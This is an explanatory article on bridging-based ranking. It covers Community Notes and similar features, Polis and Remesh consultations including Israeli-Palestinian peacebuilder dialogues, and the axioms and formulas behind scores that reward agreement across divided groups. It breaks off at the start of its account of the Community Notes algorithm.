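# Bridging-Based Ranking: Algorithms That Reward Agreement Across Divided Groups

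## What bridging-based ranking is and where it came from

Bridging-based ranking places items highest when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. An item that one side loves and the other rejects ranks low, even if the first side is much larger. The items can be posts in a social media feed, proposals in a public consultation or short fact-checking notes. A prominent example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that add context to other people's posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only when raters who tend to disagree find it helpful.

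### A population of seventy and thirty

Suppose 100 people, split into a group of 70 and a group of 30, vote on two proposals. All 70 members of the larger group approve proposal A, and nobody in the smaller group does. Proposal B gets 42 votes from the larger group and 18 from the smaller one.

| | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Everyone | Lower of the two group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70% | 0% |
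| Proposal B | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% | 60% |

Majority approval ranks A first, with 70% against 60%. A bridging score, meaning any number that measures how far an item's support crosses group lines, ranks B first. One simple bridging score is the item's lowest approval rate across the groups, where a group's approval rate is the share of its members who endorse the item. A gets 0% and B gets 60%. Other formulas can produce different rankings in harder cases.

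Under A, 30 people end up with a proposal they did not approve, and under B, 40 do. Someone who prefers B has to think that shutting out one whole group is worse than disappointing a larger number of people across both. That is easy to accept for a peace proposal or for a note that should persuade readers of every party, but much less obvious for a club choosing its summer outing.

Large social media feeds mostly rank by engagement rather than by either of these rules. The platform predicts which posts a person will click, share, comment on or spend time with, and puts those first. An angry reply can count as engagement just as a friendly one does, so if 20 of the 30 people who reject A reply angrily, they may well push it up the feed.

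In *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), the report that named the idea, Ovadya draws the same contrast using a feed with a green party and a blue party. A standard engagement algorithm infers from patterns of reactions that one user, Igor, is a green, and ranks posts for him accordingly. The bridging version puts the only post that members of both parties liked at the top, even though no green wrote it, and the most divisive post at the bottom.

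### How the idea developed

Bridging-based ranking was in use before it had that name. YourView, a non-profit site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave each participant a credibility rating, which rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Polis, an open-source tool for online consultations, asks participants to agree, disagree or pass on short statements by other participants. It then groups them by how they voted and highlights the statements that do well in every group. Its most notable use was in policymaking in Taiwan. The United Nations used Remesh, a platform on which large groups answer questions and vote on each other's answers, to look for common ground in Libya during its civil conflict.

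Twitter brought the method to social media in January 2021 with a pilot called Birdwatch. Elon Musk later renamed it Community Notes and expanded it worldwide, as Neowin's *TikTok's new "Footnotes" feature brings community fact-checking to US videos* reports. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* describes it as the most prominent product of its kind by 2025.

Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, published his report in May 2022. He knew of no perfect public example of bridging-based ranking, but he saw similarities among Birdwatch, Polis, Remesh and some experiments that Facebook appeared to be running, which moved comments up when they drew positive reactions from a diverse audience. These systems look for items that people on both sides already receive well, rather than trying to change people by showing them material from the other side. Ovadya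 cites evidence that showing people such material can increase polarization.

### Ovadya's case for it

The argument starts from the fact that a feed can show a person only a tiny part of what is available. People can turn the attention a feed gives them into money, power and status, so the ranking rule decides which behaviour is rewarded, for politicians and journalists as much as for ordinary users. Engagement ranking rewards whatever holds attention. People have good evolutionary reasons to listen when somebody says that an enemy threatens their family, whether or not it is true. Divisive material draws reactions, so the platform gives it more attention, which puts careful, factual work at a disadvantage and gives anyone who wants attention a reason to make more divisive material.

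Ovadya supports the psychological part of this argument with studies in which moral-emotional language and attacks on the other group increased engagement. The claim that ranking rules make society more divided is less certain. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about how far recommendation systems cause division, partly because they have so little access to platform data, and he assumes that the choice of ranking makes a difference.

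He argues that two popular remedies leave the incentive in place. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Messaging services such as WhatsApp already show messages chronologically, and there are signs from Kenya, India and Brazil that they share many of the problems of engagement-ranked platforms. Letting each user pick a ranking system gives readers more control, but it does little to change what content producers are rewarded for. Bridging-based ranking targets that incentive directly. It gives politicians, for example, a reason to say things their opponents also respect, because those statements gain reach.

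Ovadya writes that bridging alone is "not a silver bullet" and that platforms need other reforms too. He says some ranking systems may have to promote information that the public needs over items that are "bridge-building but frivolous". He distrusts both companies and incumbent politicians to choose the ranking rule, and would give that power to representative assemblies of the people affected, like the citizens' assemblies that France convened on climate policy.

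Critics have argued that building bridging into ranking is itself anti-democratic. Ovadya concedes that a heavy-handed version could stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism. He replies that researchers should learn to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict, perhaps from the way users interact, but this doesn't settle how to make that distinction, which is the hard part. A score based only on approval across groups will give a low rank to both a campaign for an unpopular minority's rights and a smear, because both divide opinion.

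In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who had worked with him on the technical side, expanded the idea into a framework. They treat social media feeds, tools like Polis and the human facilitators of citizens' assemblies as systems that allocate people's attention. Such a system is bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, making room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A platform could make the same feed more or less bridging by changing the weight it gives to bridging signals, which are numbers that score single items. The framework distinguishes these signals from metrics, which track whether relations between groups improve over time.

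That separation matters because an item can score well on the signal without serving the goal. Most working systems use what Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, which is support from people who would normally disagree. Puppy videos get diverse approval but do nothing to improve political debate. People on the left and the right may also share a prejudice against a third group, and an item expressing it would score well. ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction from a Catalan peace institute, adds that it is much easier to agree on a vague hope for a harmonious future than on the exact clauses of a peace agreement, as mediators know well. Ranking by diverse approval can therefore lift the vaguest statements to the top.

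### How a system can tell that an item bridges

The most direct way to find agreement across groups is to count each group's votes separately, when the organizers know the groups. The Alliance for Middle East Peace did this on Remesh with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. ICIP reports that the dialogues produced five demands to world leaders and the international community, each with over 90% support on both sides. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but someone has to name the groups first, and so decides which divide counts. Polis avoids this by forming two to five clusters from the votes in the consultation itself.

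A large platform usually does not know its raters' politics, but it can use their past ratings instead. Meta (2025) explains the principle with three imaginary contributors, Alex, Harshita and Maria, who rate the same five notes on football videos. Alex and Harshita find all five helpful, while Maria finds none helpful. None of the five appears, because the two who agree have no history of disagreeing. Later, all three find a sixth note helpful. Maria's rating makes the difference because her past ratings suggested she would disagree with the other two. X and Meta apply this idea to very many raters with matrix factorization, a method that models a sparse table of ratings using a few learned numbers for each rater and each note.

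Ovadya stresses that a method based only on patterns in past ratings does not need to understand language or interpret audio and video. This is a practical advantage because many of the regions where ranking does the most harm use languages that software handles poorly.

The drawback is that the algorithm infers the divide from the ratings, so nobody chooses which divide it uses. Meta told its Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's content decisions, that the algorithm has no data on contributors' political views or on the subject of each note. An expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* gave the example of a country with a strong liberal–conservative split whose contributors rate notes mainly by whether the post contains a meme or supports a particular football star. The algorithm would then use that divide, because it explains the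 ratings best. "People who usually disagree" therefore means people who usually rate notes differently, and whether they are also political opponents has to be checked in each country. The Oversight Board worries most about places where political, religious, language and caste divides cut across each other. If the algorithm models only one divide there, a note that misleads readers about a minority could reach consensus among the majority groups.

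The text of a comment also provides evidence. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers free classifiers that score comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, nuance and respect. Unlike vote-counting methods, a classifier can score a comment before anyone has voted on it. But it measures tone, and a courteous comment may still persuade only one side. ICIP also points out that people can't always know why a classifier gave a particular score, so it recommends these tools more for informal forums than for processes where people must be able to see that the procedure was fair.

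### Who uses it, and what they have disclosed

Four large platform companies now use bridging to select notes, and all of them started in the United States. Polis and Remesh are used in consultations and peace work.

| System | What it selects | Whose judgments count | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Community Notes | Notes on posts | Contributors | Source code and ratings data |
| Meta, Community Notes | Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts | Contributors | Outline of the method, initially built on X's code |
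| TikTok, Footnotes | Notes on short videos | Contributors | General description |
| YouTube, notes | Notes on videos | Outside evaluators | General description |
| Polis | Statements in a consultation | Participants | Source code |
| Remesh | Answers in a group dialogue | Participants | Organizers can calculate a bridging score from the results |

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaming Consensus* that they know of only two companies that have publicly disclosed a bridging algorithm for fact-checking, X and Meta. Four of the paper's seven authors work on X's system. X has disclosed far more than Meta. It publishes the source code and releases the ratings after a 48-hour delay, so outsiders can run the algorithm on the real data and estimate the scores.

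Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. It says that it "initially built" its system on X's algorithm, so the two may now differ. Meta describes a "Helpful Consensus" score that combines the number of helpful ratings with whether they come from people who have disagreed in the past, and it publishes a note when the score passes an undisclosed threshold. The company planned to release data comparable to X's but had not done so when the Oversight Board wrote its opinion, so the Board had to rely on summary figures that Meta supplied in confidence. According to Meta's help page *Community Notes*, the company was still working on how best to share such information in September 2026. By then Meta had fully launched the feature only in the United States and had begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

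TikTok and YouTube have disclosed less. Presser (2025), in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, announced Footnotes as a "bridge-based ranking system" inspired by the open-source system of other platforms, but did not give TikTok's own formula. By July 2025, nearly 80,000 American users had qualified to contribute, according to TikTok (2025). YouTube introduced its pilot in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*. According to YouTube's *Write notes on videos*, outside evaluators, who also give feedback on the site's search results and recommendations, rate the notes. Publishing a YouTube note therefore depends on agreement among raters the company has chosen, whereas X, Meta and TikTok rely on users who sign up.

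Disclosure is a smaller problem for Polis and Remesh. Polis is open source, and its standard report lets readers sort statements by their support across groups. ICIP notes that an organizer who can use a spreadsheet can apply bridging-based ranking directly to Remesh results.

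## Scoring agreement between groups: Polis, Remesh and the axioms behind them

Polis and Remesh both score a statement from its approval rates in separate groups. Polis identifies the groups from voting patterns and multiplies their approval rates. On Remesh, organizers usually define the groups beforehand, and the score is the lowest approval rate among them. The two scores mostly give similar rankings on real data, but they are based on different ideas of what bridging a divide means.

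### How Polis gets from votes to a score

A Polis conversation starts with a question and a few statements from the organizer, and participants can add more statements as they vote. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation that follows.

Polis puts the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations, with medians of 332 participants, 128 statements and 32.5 votes per participant.

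Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is 0.4, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. Polis also drops participants with fewer than seven votes, since their rows would consist almost entirely of averages.

Each participant is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are statements. Principal component analysis finds the two directions along which participants differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. People who voted on few statements land near the middle of the map whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis divides the total number of statements by the number a participant voted on, then multiplies that participant's distance from the centre by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

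Polis then groups participants using k-means clustering. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries every k from two to five and chooses the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close participants are to their own group with how close they are to the others. A new number of groups must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing as votes arrive.

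Only then does Polis score the statements. For each group it estimates the approval rate as

(1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all groups gives group-aware consensus. This last step doesn't use the filled-in averages, though they helped assign people to groups.

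Because the score is a product, one low rate lowers it sharply. Suppose there are two large groups and a third with only ten members. If 95% of each large group agrees with a statement and all ten members of the small group reject it, the score is about 0.08. A statement with 70% support in all three groups scores 0.34. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project (the non-profit behind Polis) that uses a slightly different name for the score, this is intended: even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high.

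The scores can only be compared within one conversation. A statement that 80% of every group supports gets 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

### How much depends on the grouping

The small group is protected only if the clustering separates it from the others. K-means minimizes the total distance between participants and the centres of their clusters, and splitting off a few dissenters may hardly reduce that total. If they aren't split off, they count as part of a larger group, where their votes barely change the approval rate. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) questions whether this objective suits deliberation and points to "fair clustering" methods that aim to represent participants' attitudes fairly.

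The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary a lot with the choice of groups. The order in which votes arrive can affect those groups, because Polis starts each update from the previous one instead of clustering all the votes from scratch. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations. The new calculation gave more groups in 33 of the others and fewer in nine. It is not known which number is better. Polis also can't find that there is just one group, because its search starts at two.

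Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *The Structure of Bridging*. They found it while checking their own implementation of the Polis method on a conversation with 371 statements. Their scores matched the official ones exactly when they used Polis's groups. When they used groups from their own k-means run, designed to stay as close to Polis as possible, one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall rankings remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the discrepancy matters little to an organizer who wants a general picture but more to one who plans to act on the top three statements.

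Polis also influences which votes it receives, because it more often shows statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that many participants support. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight in this selection of one everyone disagreed with, if they are otherwise equal. In conversations from March 2025 to July 2026, a bug disabled this weighting, so every statement had the same chance of appearing.

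### Remesh and the peacebuilders

Remesh's minimum-approval score is the lowest approval rate in any group the organizers have named. It avoids the clustering problem when they already know which divide matters.

The minimum-approval score gives each group the same influence, however many participants it has. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. The score was useful there because the researchers expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn people away to even it out.

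The project had three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Dividing people only into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side. Each group first held its own dialogue, and around 100 people took part in these. Among other things, they named red lines, meaning things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. Some of these matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organizers shared such results with the other groups to build trust before a joint dialogue with around 120 participants.

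Every dialogue followed the same procedure. Participants answered open questions and voted on a sample of each other's answers, and Remesh predicted the votes they had not cast. The team then picked the answers with the most support across groups. A language model condensed these into a short list of statements, and reviewers from each side checked them. Finally, all participants voted on every statement, with no predictions or AI involved, so anyone could check the count.

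Konya and colleagues selected statements using two lists, one based on the minimum and the other on the Community Notes model, which estimates a statement's support after allowing for the sides people are on. They kept every statement that made either list. They added the second list because they also wanted to divide people by age, gender and religiosity, and having more groups makes it more likely that one wrong prediction for one subgroup will exclude a good statement from the first list.

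The joint dialogue produced the five demands to world leaders mentioned earlier and five messages to residents of the region. In the final vote, approval in the least supportive group ranged from 90% to 94% across the demands and from 84% to 96% across the messages. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among the demands. The message calling for an end to occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest approval, at 84%, but participants still ranked it second in priority among the five messages.

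These are high numbers for such a conflict, but all the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and Konya and colleagues stress that their views do not represent those of the wider populations. The project also did not compare its selection rule with another. A statement with at least 84% support in every group has at least 84% support overall, so a plain majority count might have found the same ten. The project shows that a bridging procedure can work during a war and that people on all sides will take part, but not how much of the agreement was due to the score.

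Konya and colleagues also suspect that scores based on agreement favour bland or abstract statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) provides some evidence against this, finding no significant link between statements' ambiguity and their minimum-approval scores in any of four Polis datasets. But that result only covers statements open to several readings, and a clear statement can still commit nobody to anything, so the concern about blandness remains.

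The minimum has another weakness. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, who had used the score in earlier work on Remesh, point out that the least agreeable group determines it completely. If approval in that group stays at 50%, the score is 50% whether the other groups are at 51% or 99%. Their alternative gives each group a weight of

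e^(α(b − a)) · s^β

where a is the group's approval rate, b the lowest rate in any group, and s the group's share of the population. The organizer chooses α and β. With a very large α and β at zero, only the lowest group counts, and the result is the minimum again. With α at 5 and β at zero, a group at 90% gets about an eighth of the weight of a group at 50%, so its enthusiasm counts for something. Raising β gives larger groups more influence. The formula is flexible, but somebody has to choose two numbers, and participants may reasonably ask why those two.

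### Equal rates or equal numbers

Suppose the population is again split into groups of 70 and 30, as in the first section, and exactly 60 people approve each of several statements. The statements differ only in how many of their approvers come from each group.

| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Minimum | Product | Cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
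| 60 | 0 | 86% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 12 | 69% and 40% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 576 |
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | **0.60** | 0.36 | 756 |
| 36 | 24 | 51% and 80% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 864 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | **0.43** | **900** |

The minimum is highest when the approval rates are equal, at 42 and 18 approvers. The product keeps rising until the numbers of approvers are equal, at 30 and 30. Blair and colleagues, who use this example, trace the difference to two ideals. Under the first, which they call proportionality, a statement with a given number of approvers bridges best if the same share of each group approves. The second is connectivity. Every approver in one group forms a connection with every approver in the other, and a statement bridges best if it creates the most connections. The last column counts these pairs. With the group sizes fixed, the product is the number of pairs divided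 by 70 × 30, so the two columns rise together.

In the bottom row, Polis ranks a statement that 40 of the 70 people in the larger group do not approve above one that 60% of each group approves. That would be a strange result in a negotiation between two parties, since most of one party does not approve the winning statement. Connectivity makes more sense when the aim is to find opinions that link individuals across a divide and no group has to ratify anything.

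The choice between the minimum and the product may seldom matter in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* reports that the minimum closely tracks the product on its Polis data. The larger issue is how the groups are formed, which Blair and colleagues set out to address.

### Replacing one division with many

Their objection applies to both Polis and Remesh, which each divide participants once and so may miss splits that matter. In a consultation on transport, people may divide over car use, over taxes, and over whether the city or the state should decide, and those who agree on one of these may disagree on another.

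Blair and colleagues take their divisions from the statements themselves, so nobody has to name groups or choose a number of clusters. Every statement y splits the population into those who approve of it and those who disapprove. If another statement x has a high approval rate on both sides of that split, x bridges the divide over y. The method scores x on each such split and averages the scores.

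In a small example from the paper with six voters, voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. The score for x depends on how it does on each side of the split over y. One of y's two approvers also approves x, a rate of 1/2, and three of y's four disapprovers approve x, a rate of 3/4. The minimum gives x a score of 1/2 on this split, and the product gives 3/8. With more statements, x's final score would be the average over all the splits.

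Blair and colleagues prove that any score satisfying three axioms must average over all the splits, rather than use only the worst split or the most important ones.

- Additivity: if two sets of statements put to the same voters form one larger set, the score of x in the larger set is the average of its scores in the two, weighted by their sizes.
- Anonymity: the score depends on how people voted and never on who they are.
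- Homogeneity: if every voter is copied the same number of times, the score stays the same.

The proof first uses additivity to split the set of statements into single statements, so the score of x must be an average of its scores against each statement y. By anonymity, the score against y can depend only on how many voters approve both statements, only x, only y, or neither. By homogeneity, only each count's share of the total matters. These shares are equivalent to the approval rates of x among voters who approve y and among those who don't, together with the relative sizes of those two groups, so the score against y must be a function of these rates and sizes.

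The homogeneity axiom excludes a raw count of cross-group pairs, because that count would quadruple if the population doubled. The anonymity axiom excludes the peacebuilders' method, because the minimum across named groups could change if an Israeli and a Palestinian participant exchanged ballots. Participants' identities were central to that project, so an organizer in a similar position has good reason to reject anonymity.

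Additivity restricts the choice of scoring rule more than the other axioms do. It excludes both scoring x by its worst split and Polis's clustering, where adding a few statements can redraw all the groups. It also makes every statement count equally. If participants submit ten versions of a complaint about parking, the divide over parking gets ten times the weight of a divide that appears in only one statement. Blair and colleagues answer that contentious issues naturally attract more statements and that moderators remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements. But that would give up the equal average that the axioms were meant to justify, and someone would have to judge which statements are platitudes.

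### Pairwise disagreement

The axioms say that the score is an average over splits, but they don't say how to score a single split. For the connectivity ideal, Blair and colleagues propose counting the cross-group pairs. Let w be the share of voters on one side of the split, and a₁ and a₂ the approval rates of x on the two sides. Among n voters, x has n·w·a₁ approvers on one side and n·(1 − w)·a₂ on the other, and multiplying these gives the number of pairs. Dividing by n² removes the effect of population size, and a factor of 4 makes the highest possible score 1. The result is the pairwise disagreement score:

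4w(1 − w)a₁a₂

This is Polis's product with an extra factor for the sizes of the two sides. The factor is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for 90 to 10, and about 0.04 for 99 to 1. A statement that only a few people reject therefore hardly affects the scores of other statements, which makes sense if the aim is to bridge divides across the whole population.

Three further conditions determine this formula up to a constant multiplier. First, the score must depend only on where the approvers are, not on how the disapprovers are divided between the sides, which excludes Polis's own product. Second, for any fixed group sizes, the score must rank statements as the product does, which excludes the minimum. Third, when the approval rates on the two sides are equal, halving both must cut the score to a quarter, which excludes variants such as the square root of the formula.

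The name comes from a second way of reaching the score. Two voters' disagreement is the share of statements on which they voted differently, so it is 0.3 if they differed on 30 statements out of 100. Adding up the disagreements of all pairs of people who approve x and dividing by n² gives the pairwise disagreement score again, up to a constant. Among the six voters from before, voter 1 approves both x and y, while voters 2, 3 and 4 approve only x, so three pairs of x's approvers disagree about y. Those are exactly the pairs that cross the split over y. Both methods count every case in which a statement divides a pair of x's approvers, the first going statement by statement and the second pair by pair.

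This is almost literally the first section's idea of support from people who usually disagree, and it needs no groups. The score is proportional to the square of x's overall approval rate times the average disagreement among its approvers, so it trades popularity against diversity. Suppose statement A has 72% approval and an average disagreement of 0.3 among its approvers, and statement B has 50% and 0.5. A gets 0.72² × 0.3, or about 0.16, and B gets about 0.13, so the more popular statement ranks higher.

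The axioms don't firmly settle whether the approval rate should be squared. If halving the approval rates on both sides must halve the score, rather than quarter it, a similar set of axioms leads to what Blair and colleagues call harmonic pairwise disagreement, which uses the approval rate without squaring it. A then gets about 0.22 and B gets 0.25, which reverses their order. Blair and colleagues call the two conditions equally natural.

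### The p-mean family

For the proportionality ideal, Blair and colleagues arrive at a whole family of scores. A p-mean combines the approval rates on the two sides of a split as

(w·a₁^p + (1 − w)·a₂^p)^(1/p)

for a number p that is at most 1. At p = 1 this is simply the overall approval rate, and the distribution of the approvers doesn't matter. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, and in the limit, at minus infinity, only the lower rate counts and the formula becomes Remesh's minimum. At p = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, the p-mean is a weighted geometric average.

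A lower p penalizes uneven support more heavily. In the earlier example, the statement with 42 and 18 approvers scores 0.60 for every p because both groups approve it at the same rate. The statement with 30 and 30 approvers, whose approval rates differ between the groups, scores 0.60 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 0, 0.52 at p = −1 and 0.43 at minus infinity.

Here too, three conditions lead to the family. First, the score must come from transforming each side's approval rate separately and averaging the results by group size. This excludes mixtures such as half the minimum plus half the overall approval rate. Second, halving both rates must halve the score, which excludes pairwise disagreement. Third, for a fixed number of approvers, equal rates must give the highest score. This excludes values of p above 1, which give a higher score when support is concentrated on one side. Two requirements are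 enough to get the minimum alone. The score must rank statements as the minimum does, and a statement with 60% approval on both sides must score 0.6.

The axioms do not determine the value of p, so anyone who uses the family has to decide how far a large gain on one side can make up for a small loss on the other. The earlier formula for Remesh represented this choice with α.

### Tests on elections and on Polis data

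Blair and colleagues compared three scores on real votes: pairwise disagreement, group-aware consensus, and the p-mean at minus infinity, which is Remesh's minimum averaged over splits. The first data came from experiments that let voters approve as many candidates as they liked during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The 2002 data covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data covered 2,836 voters and 12 candidates.

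In 2002, pairwise disagreement put Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. The other two scores put Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, who had only 30% approval but a more varied set of supporters. Both choices are defensible. In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval among the leading candidates, 47%, and came first under pairwise disagreement and the p-mean. Group-aware consensus placed him 11th out of 12 and ranked Arlette Laguiller first, though her support was more concentrated. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular clusters that k-means produced.

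They argue that Bayrou beats Laguiller on both approval and diversity of supporters, so no reasonable score should prefer her. But they measure diversity as the average disagreement among a candidate's approvers, which is one of the two components of pairwise disagreement, so that score was bound to pass the test. The p-mean has no such built-in advantage, so its agreement on Bayrou is better evidence. A bridging score that ranks a broadly popular centrist next to last does look wrong.

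The second test measured how missing votes affected the rankings. The researchers deleted part of the election data, recalculated each score's ranking, and compared it with the ranking from the full data, repeating this 20 times at each level of deletion. When the deletions were random, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to their original rankings, but group-aware consensus became noticeably less reliable once more than half the votes were missing. When the deletions imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the group-aware consensus ranking at low levels of data was negatively correlated with the original in both elections. In the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, participants typically voted on about 15% of the possible participant-statement pairs, which is within the range where group-aware consensus did badly.

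This is a serious result for Polis, though the elections may exaggerate it. Like Polis, the researchers' copy of the method drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. A voter who keeps 15% of 16 votes has two or three left, so if the filter applied after the deletions, it would have removed nearly everyone. In Gelauff's conversations the typical participant voted more than 30 times, so the filter does far less harm there. The test also measures only whether rankings survive missing data, not whether they are good, and a score that always ranked the candidates alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

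Blair and colleagues also prove that their estimates approach the true scores as the number of voters grows, assuming that whether someone votes on a statement does not depend on their opinions. The number of voters required grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements, but the constants are so large that for 54 statements, with 15.7% of votes present, the paper's formula requires more than a billion participants to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Blair and colleagues rely on the experiments to show that far fewer people are enough.

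Those figures, 54 statements and 15.7%, describe a real Polis conversation among 339 people about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the third test. Each score chose a different winner:

| Score | What the top statement says | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| p-mean at minus infinity | No business should be able to pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
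| Group-aware consensus | Customers will have to pay more, and may start to spend less and go out less | 59% |

There is no known right answer here, and the paper treats the case as descriptive. The p-mean's choice beats Polis's on both approval and diversity of supporters. Pairwise disagreement, which uses a squared approval rate, picked the least specific of the three. One conversation is weak evidence, but an organizer looking for concrete proposals might keep this result in mind.

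None of these tests measured what participants thought of the results. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by the one from Polis. The trial compared whole summaries, so it can't show whether the bridging score caused the difference.

### Measuring division instead of agreement

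Related research looks for the statements that divide people most, using rankings, where each person puts all the proposals in order, instead of approvals. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) extends a measure that Navarrete and colleagues developed for data from the 2022 French and Brazilian elections. To find how divisive a proposal x is, the measure splits people by whether they rank x above or below another proposal y, then calculates the gap between x's average position in the two groups. The divisiveness of x is the average gap over all y.

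This measure has nearly the same structure as that of Blair and colleagues, but it averages a difference rather than a level of support. Low divisiveness is therefore not the same as bridging, since a proposal that everybody ranks last has no gap.

Group size raises the same problem in both. Colley and colleagues multiply each gap by the factor 4w(1 − w) raised to a power α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, group size has no effect, so one person with eccentric views can make a proposal look extremely divisive. In their example with ten people, the two proposals ranked most divisive at α = 0 each have one person disagreeing with the other nine, while the top two at α = 1 split the group five to five. Pairwise disagreement uses the same factor with α = 1.

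The axioms for bridging lead to a unique formula, but those for divisiveness can contradict each other. In *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, Endriss (2026) proves this with two voters: one ranks three proposals a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. Both voters rank b second, so it should not be among the most divisive. By symmetry a and c must tie, so both are the most divisive. But a and b are next to each other in both rankings, which makes them near-copies by the usual definition in voting theory, and it seems reasonable that no third proposal should come between near-copies in the order of divisiveness. Since a and c are both at the top, b would have to be there too, which contradicts the first condition. No measure can therefore satisfy all these conditions, though each looks mild. Endriss cautions that an axiom is never an absolute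 requirement, and this applies equally to axioms that are compatible. He leaves approval votes, the kind that Polis and Remesh collect, to later work.

### Choices the axioms leave open

The scores also differ in how they account for people who disapprove. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, 30 from each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 people who disapprove are in the larger group. If each group has 50 members, 20 people in each disapprove.

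| | Groups of 70 and 30 | Groups of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Product (Polis) | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Minimum (Remesh) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The product is higher when the opposition comes from one group, and the minimum is higher when it is spread evenly. Pairwise disagreement is the same in both cases. If approval from a varied set of people is especially valuable, then disapproval from a varied set may be especially worrying, which supports the product. Researchers who study veto power argue that a large, like-minded bloc of dissatisfied people is worse than scattered discontent and should be able to stop a proposal, which supports the minimum. Blair and colleagues see no decisive answer and chose the condition about disapprovers for pairwise disagreement to stay neutral. That choice still takes a position, because under that score a group of 40 united opponents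 counts for no more than 40 people who have nothing else in common.

The method also gives shared disapproval the same weight as shared approval when it measures how similar two people are. Two voters who both reject a fringe candidate count as just as similar as two who share a favourite. This is reasonable for statements, because rejecting a statement amounts to accepting its opposite, but it is doubtful for candidates, for which Blair and colleagues suggest a distance that ignores shared rejections.

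The average over splits also cannot distinguish a polarized population from a varied one. If two equal camps disagree about everything, two people chosen at random are in opposite camps half the time, so their average disagreement is about 0.5. It is also about 0.5 in a population where everyone decides each question by tossing a coin. A statement with 60% support spread evenly across the population gets roughly the same pairwise disagreement score in both cases, although only the first population has two sides to bring together.

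## How Community Notes separates viewpoint from helpfulness

Community Notes measures agreement across a divide without first sorting people into groups. It gives each rater a position on a single line, estimates how much of a note's support those positions can explain, and scores the note on the support that remains. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues developed this algorithm at Twitter during the Birdwatch pilot and introduced it in *Birdwatch* (2022). X has since added a great deal to the system, but the same model is still at its core.

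### What the pilot had to work with

Birdwatch began with a supermajority rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". But people choose which notes they rate, so under such a rule a note can pass on ratings from one party alone. Twitter did not know its raters' politics, so Wojcik and colleagues had to infer the raters' viewpoints from their ratings. Each rating, however, reflects both the quality of the note and the opinions of the rater.

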